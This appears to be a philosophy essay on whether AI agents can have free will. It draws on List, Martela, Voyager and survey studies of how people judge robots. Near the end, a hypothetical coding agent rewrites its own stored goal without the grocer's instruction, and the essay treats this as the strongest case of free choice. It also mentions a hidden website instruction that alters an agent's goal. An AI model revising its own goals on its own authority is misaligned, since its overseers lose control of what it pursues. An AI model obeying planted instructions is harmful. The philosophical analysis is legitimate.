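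List is mainly interested in the conditions for free will, and he doesn't claim that any particular system has it. Premise 1 adapts an idea from Daniel Dennett, who described explaining something by its beliefs and desires as taking an "intentional stance" towards it. Dennett held that anything we can usefully predict in this way is an agent by definition. List treats the success of such explanations only as evidence of agency, just as the success of explanations that mention gravity is evidence that gravity exists.

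Suppose the coding agent compresses the product photos, and the grocer asks why it did that instead of shortening the product descriptions. A good answer might be that the agent wanted a faster page and believed the photos were slowing it down. This answer assumes that the agent had more than one option, compared them in light of a goal and chose one. List thinks all explanations of this kind make the same assumption, whether about voters, shoppers or machines.

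The agent has control if its belief about the photos makes the difference to what it does. List gives two tests for this. Without the belief, the agent would not have compressed the photos. With the belief, it would still have compressed them in slightly different circumstances, for example if the grocer had worded his request differently. The exact electrical state of the chips fails the first test, because the agent would still have compressed the photos even if a few charges had been different.

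Very simple systems don't qualify as free choosers. List sees no need to say that a chess computer chooses its moves, even though it seems to compare them and pick the best one, because a rule that assigns one move to each position would explain its play equally well. He adds that we may be unable to state the rule without mentioning what the computer is trying to achieve, in which case the explanation would involve choice after all.

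### Alternatives in a deterministic system

A computer's state at one moment normally fixes its state at the next, so it seems unable to do anything except what it does. List answers that an agent's alternatives depend on its state as an agent, and a description of that state leaves out most of the physical detail. He sets out a formal model in *Free will, determinism, and the possibility of doing otherwise* (2012) and a plainer version in *Agential possibilities* (2023).

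In a simple example of the model, Ruth is standing at the fruit shelf at noon. She wants something sour for a cake and believes that either lemons or limes would do. This is agent-level state A. Many arrangements of the particles in her body and the shop would put her in state A, including p₁, p₂ and p₃. Another arrangement, p₄, would put her in state B, in which she has just remembered that she has lemons at home.

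| Physical state at noon | Agent-level state at noon | What the laws of physics lead her to do next |
| --- | --- | --- |
| p₁ | A | Take lemons |
| p₂ | A | Take lemons |
| p₃ | A | Take limes |
| p₄ | B | Take nothing |

Each physical state has only one outcome, so this small world is deterministic. Now let σ(p) be the agent-level state that the physical state p produces. Then

σ(p₁) = σ(p₂) = σ(p₃) = A.

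For List, an action is possible for an agent in state A if at least one physical state that produces A leads to that action. The model also assumes that Ruth's earlier history as an agent is the same in the first three rows. Taking lemons and taking limes are therefore both possible for her at noon. In the model, more than one action can be possible for an agent even when only one future is physically possible. According to List, the usual argument for incompatibilism assumes that this can't happen.

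*No Easy Compatibilism* objects that Ruth is in only one of the rows. If she is in p₁, she will take lemons, and the fact that p₃ would have led to limes doesn't make limes available to her. Suppose a video game player seems able to reach either of two endings, but the hidden state of the code already leads to one of them. If the player found this out, they would conclude that the other ending had never been available. On this view, List's alternatives reflect only our ignorance of the details. To count them as real, he has to explain why we may ignore part of the physical past or the laws of nature when we ask what someone can do. Gebharter (2019), in *Free will as a higher-level phenomenon*, also argues that physical determinism would remove the agent's alternatives. He uses a probabilistic model built on assumptions to which he thinks List is committed.

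List replies first that we should believe in whatever our best theories of a subject require, and theories of choice require options. Adding an option can change what people are likely to do even if nobody takes it. Critics answer that these theories need only options that are open as far as anyone knows. List's second reply draws on the linguist Angelika Kratzer, who argued that "can" always means "can in view of" something. A judge who asks whether a murderer could have acted otherwise wants to know what was possible in view of the murderer's capacities, not in view of every particle in his body.

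Kratzer's point explains why we ordinarily ignore the particles. But an incompatibilist can say that the judge would ask a different question if he knew the particles had determined the outcome. So List hasn't fully answered the objection, but the objection counts against Ruth's freedom as much as the coding agent's, unless her brain is less deterministic than a computer.

Language models are a real case similar to the table. Many systems choose among likely next words using numbers that a computer calculates from a starting value, called a seed. Two runs of the coding agent could have the same goals and evidence but different seeds, so that one starts with the photos and the other with the code. Both actions are possible in List's sense, but the result looks like luck.

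List considers the same worry about people, and replies by distinguishing what an agent can do from what it has reason to do or endorses. Martin Luther could have taken back his criticism of the Church, but he endorsed defending it. Similarly, a seed might determine which of two good repairs the coding agent tries first without determining whether it tries to repair the page. If the seed also determined whether customers' card numbers were safe, we would think the agent had poor control, not that it was free.

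List accepts that his view would fail if psychology were deterministic, so that a person's state as an agent left only one action open. Operators can come close to this with a language model by fixing the random seed, since the same text will then usually produce the same reply. Even then, two texts that give the agent the same beliefs and goals in different words could lead to different actions, which would be enough to give it alternatives in List's sense. But this dependence on wording is hardly a kind of openness worth having. The condition of control probably matters more for machines.

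### Martela's two cases

Martela (2025) goes further than List, arguing in *Artificial intelligence and free will* that some systems already meet the three conditions. He considers agents that combine a language model with memory, planning and a way of acting. In ZME Science's *Does AI have free will?*, he explains that something has free will if we can't understand its behaviour without assuming that it makes free choices. He calls this "functional" free will.

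*AI meets the conditions for having free will*, a paper from Aalto University, describes two cases, Voyager and a fictional military drone called Spitenik. Voyager plays Minecraft, a computer game in which players explore a world, gather materials and build things. According to the *Voyager* paper, one part of the system keeps proposing tasks that lead it to explore, and another stores code for the skills it has learned. A third part improves the code using error messages, feedback from the game and the system's own checks. Voyager works by sending text to GPT-4, now an old model, without changing the model's weights.

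Voyager is a fairly good example. It sets itself tasks, could set itself different ones, and acts differently depending on which task it has set. But its designers gave it the aim of exploring as much as possible, and it seems to have no way of deciding that it has explored enough. The drone is less useful as evidence because it is fictional. It can show what the conditions imply, but not that any existing machine meets them.

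List thinks the word "functional" could wrongly suggest a lesser kind of free will. In his view, free will exists only at the level of agents, so there is no superior "physical" kind to compare it with. Neuroscience News reports that, on Martela's findings, moral accountability may shift from developers to AI agents. List is more careful, holding that free will is necessary but not sufficient for responsibility, because a responsible agent must also be able to think about moral questions. He thinks great apes probably have free will without this ability.

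### Whether a useful explanation is a true one

Treating something as an agent can be useful even if it isn't one. In principle, a machine could have a vast table that lists a sensible reply to every conversation that fits into an hour. We could predict its replies well by supposing that it had beliefs and goals, but it would only be looking up entries. *Interrogating artificial agency* argues that we have to consider how an AI system is built, as well as how it behaves, to judge whether it is an agent.

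List can agree, because he treats a useful explanation only as evidence, just as a driving licence is evidence that someone can drive. Looking inside the system provides more evidence. He cites Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann, who argue that a system trained to predict text may do better if some of its states work as beliefs about the world. He also cites Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark, who found individual units in language models that track places and dates. This work suggests that the models do more than look up replies, but it doesn't show that they choose, since an atlas also represents places.

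List's test also seems to make an AI system's freedom depend on people's ability to explain its behavior. He says we can attribute choice to a system if it is so complex that other explanations are practically infeasible. But researchers might one day learn to explain every output mechanically, and it would be odd if this took away the system's free will, since the system itself would not have changed.

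List's account of control offers a better defence. A complete mechanical explanation of why the coding agent compressed the photos would leave out the fact that it would have done so for the same reason in countless other physical states. That fact doesn't depend on what anyone can explain. However, a chess computer would also capture an undefended queen in countless physical states. If this pattern is what matters, the chess computer and the coding agent differ only in degree. List allows that free will may come in degrees, so he could accept this, but he would then have less reason to exclude the chess computer altogether.

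### Whether choosing requires consciousness

List thinks that a system could meet all three conditions without experiencing anything. In *When Do Robots Have Free Will?* (in a volume edited by Feltz, Missal and Sims), Nahmias, Allen and Loveall suggest why many people find this hard to believe. They think that a free agent's choices must matter to it, and that nothing can matter to a being that cannot feel satisfaction when things go well or disappointment when they go badly.

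They tested whether ordinary judgements fit this idea. In their first study, 324 students read about either robots that look and act just like people or human beings doing the same things. One character cried out when a car door closed on a hand, and another hesitated between two boxes of cereal. The students rated statements about free will, responsibility, emotions and other capacities on a seven-point scale. They attributed much less free will to the robots than to the humans, a difference of about one and a half standard deviations.

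Some of the students had read that the robots learned from experience, and others had read that the robots' makers had programmed them with everything they needed to know. This difference had no detectable effect on the ratings, although historical externalists might expect it to matter. Perhaps people picture all robots as programmed in advance, even those described as learning from experience.

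Students who thought that the robots were conscious attributed more free will to them, but those students may have differed from the rest in other ways. In a second study, the researchers therefore told 278 students either that the robots were conscious or that they only seemed to be. Those who read about conscious robots attributed more free will to them, a difference of about a quarter of a standard deviation that was only just statistically significant (p = 0.05). The groups did not clearly differ in how responsible they thought the robots were or how well they thought the robots could reason.

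The difference in free will ratings disappeared once the researchers controlled for how much each student thought the robots could feel emotions, including guilt and pride. Believing that the robots experienced sounds and smells made no separate difference. This fits the idea that people connect free will with caring about things. But the students rated emotions and free will in the same survey, so we can't tell which judgement influenced the other. They also all attended one American university. Even a clearer result would only be evidence about when people attribute free will, and List could reply that those people are mistaken.

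*The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses these findings to argue against List. It holds that his conditions are necessary but not sufficient, and that strong free will also requires the ability to revise one's ultimate goals on the basis of values. It argues that this ability requires consciousness and emotions, which current AI systems lack.

The requirement about goals is plausible, but it is less clear that revising goals requires feeling. The soldier's son who became a peace activist began to change when killing made him uneasy, but a system without feelings could discover that two of its values conflict. If Nahmias and colleagues are right, the discovery wouldn't matter to the system. That may be a good reason not to blame or praise it, but it doesn't show that the system was unable to choose.

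### The argument from parity

None of these objections depends on where the parts of a choice are. Someone might add that a coding agent can't be the one choosing, because it needs a prompt to start it, files to remember with and tools to act with. An argument from parity replies by comparing machines with people:

1. People often rely on outside things to make choices and to keep to them.
2. This reliance doesn't by itself make their choices unfree.
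3. If it doesn't make people's choices unfree, similar reliance doesn't by itself make a machine's choices unfree.
4. Therefore a machine's reliance on prompts, memory files and tools doesn't by itself show that it can't choose freely.

Ruth's shopping list and Martin's locked drinks cabinet support the first two premises. The argument works just as well if Ruth's list is only a tool, so it doesn't need the extended mind thesis. It also proves fairly little. A pocket calculator relies on the person pressing its keys, and the argument gives us no reason to think a calculator chooses anything.

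Premise 3 is the most open to question, because machines may rely on outside things differently than people do. Ruth can still choose fruit if she loses her list, whereas a language model produces nothing without some text to start from. But text gives the model what both the senses and a notebook give a person, and a person who had never perceived anything couldn't choose fruit either.

The philosopher Sven Nyholm argues that because people start and supervise what AI systems do, we should regard these systems as collaborating with people, not acting on their own. Christian List replies that a system may exercise free will while working on a task, even if someone has to start it. He compares such a system to a hibernating animal, whose agency is dormant for part of the year. He also imagines a drone that guards a coastline for months and responds to threats nobody defined in advance.

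A more serious reply is that people can choose, question and abandon their supports, while a machine's supports are set by its operators. These three abilities should be considered separately. Choosing one's supports can't be essential to free choice, because nobody chooses their native language or the rules they grow up with. Machines also produce some of their own supports, as Voyager does when it stores a new skill.

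Being able to question a support matters more. Otto can notice that an entry in his notebook isn't in his handwriting, and he can ask a friend if he is unsure. A coding agent might notice that an unknown account has edited its goal. But if everything it reads passes through its operator's software, the operator could change the file and delete the record of the change, leaving the agent with nothing to check the file against. This real difference between most people and some machines comes from the machine's situation. A prisoner whose jailer controlled all her news would be in a similar position, and engineers could give a machine several independent sources of information.

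Martin can abandon a support by no longer locking his cabinet, but a coding agent usually can't delete its standing instructions or leave its harness. Yet Martin can't discard his own memory, and this doesn't make him unfree, because he can decide that a particular memory is wrong. Similarly, an agent that can't delete an old note might disregard it when tests show that it is out of date, and so depart from one of its supports for a good reason. If the operator resets the agent whenever it does this, the agent has very little of Martin's freedom.

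The reply therefore succeeds against a system that must accept whatever its operator gives it, but not against machines in general. It also does not address other objections to premise 3, such as the enactive claim that an agent needs a self-maintaining body, or the worry that designers have settled a machine's values in advance.

### Who has control in three systems

Suppose first that the grocer types "Make the checkout page load faster" and leaves the method to the agent. The agent runs some tests, concludes that the photos are the problem and compresses them. Its belief about the photos explains why it worked on them and not on the descriptions. The grocer didn't know the photos were the problem. The agent formed this belief by using its tools, and without the test results the model could only have guessed. Control over the method therefore lies with the whole running system, not with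 the model alone.

The agent worked on the checkout page rather than the home page mainly because of what the grocer wanted. The agent's own goal also made a difference, since without it the agent would have left the page alone. But if the agent adopts whatever goal a prompt contains, it controls only how to pursue the goal, which the human sets. An agent that would refuse to hide the button for cancelling an order also has some control over the goal, like an employee who accepts one task but would turn down another.

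In the second system, the agent can also revise the goals in its memory file. After a week it finds that customers give up because they see the postage cost only at the last step, and that page speed hardly matters to them. It replaces the line about speed with "Goal: show the postage cost earlier", although the grocer's instructions have not changed. It would have left the line alone without this discovery, and it would have made the same change if it had learned this from customers' emails.

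Here the whole system has control, because the model made the judgement in one conversation and only the file could carry the new goal into the next. This is the best candidate of the three for free choice, though the agent changed its goal to serve another, helping the grocer to sell food, which it did not set and may be unable to change. Access to the file is not enough for control. If a hidden instruction on a website had caused the agent to rewrite the line, whoever wrote the instruction would have controlled the change, and nobody would have controlled it if a software fault had altered the file.

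In the third system, a technician has to approve every command before it runs. If she reads each command and rejects those she thinks unwise, she controls which commands run. The system still controls what it proposes, and her veto doesn't prevent it from choosing, just as a shop's buyer can choose the stock even if the manager has to sign every order.

Suppose that after a few hundred sensible commands, the technician starts approving them without reading them. She can still stop any command, but the changes to the page no longer depend on her judgement. Control over them has passed to the system, although nobody has altered its model, files or permissions. If a bad command gets through, the technician is still to blame for not reading it.
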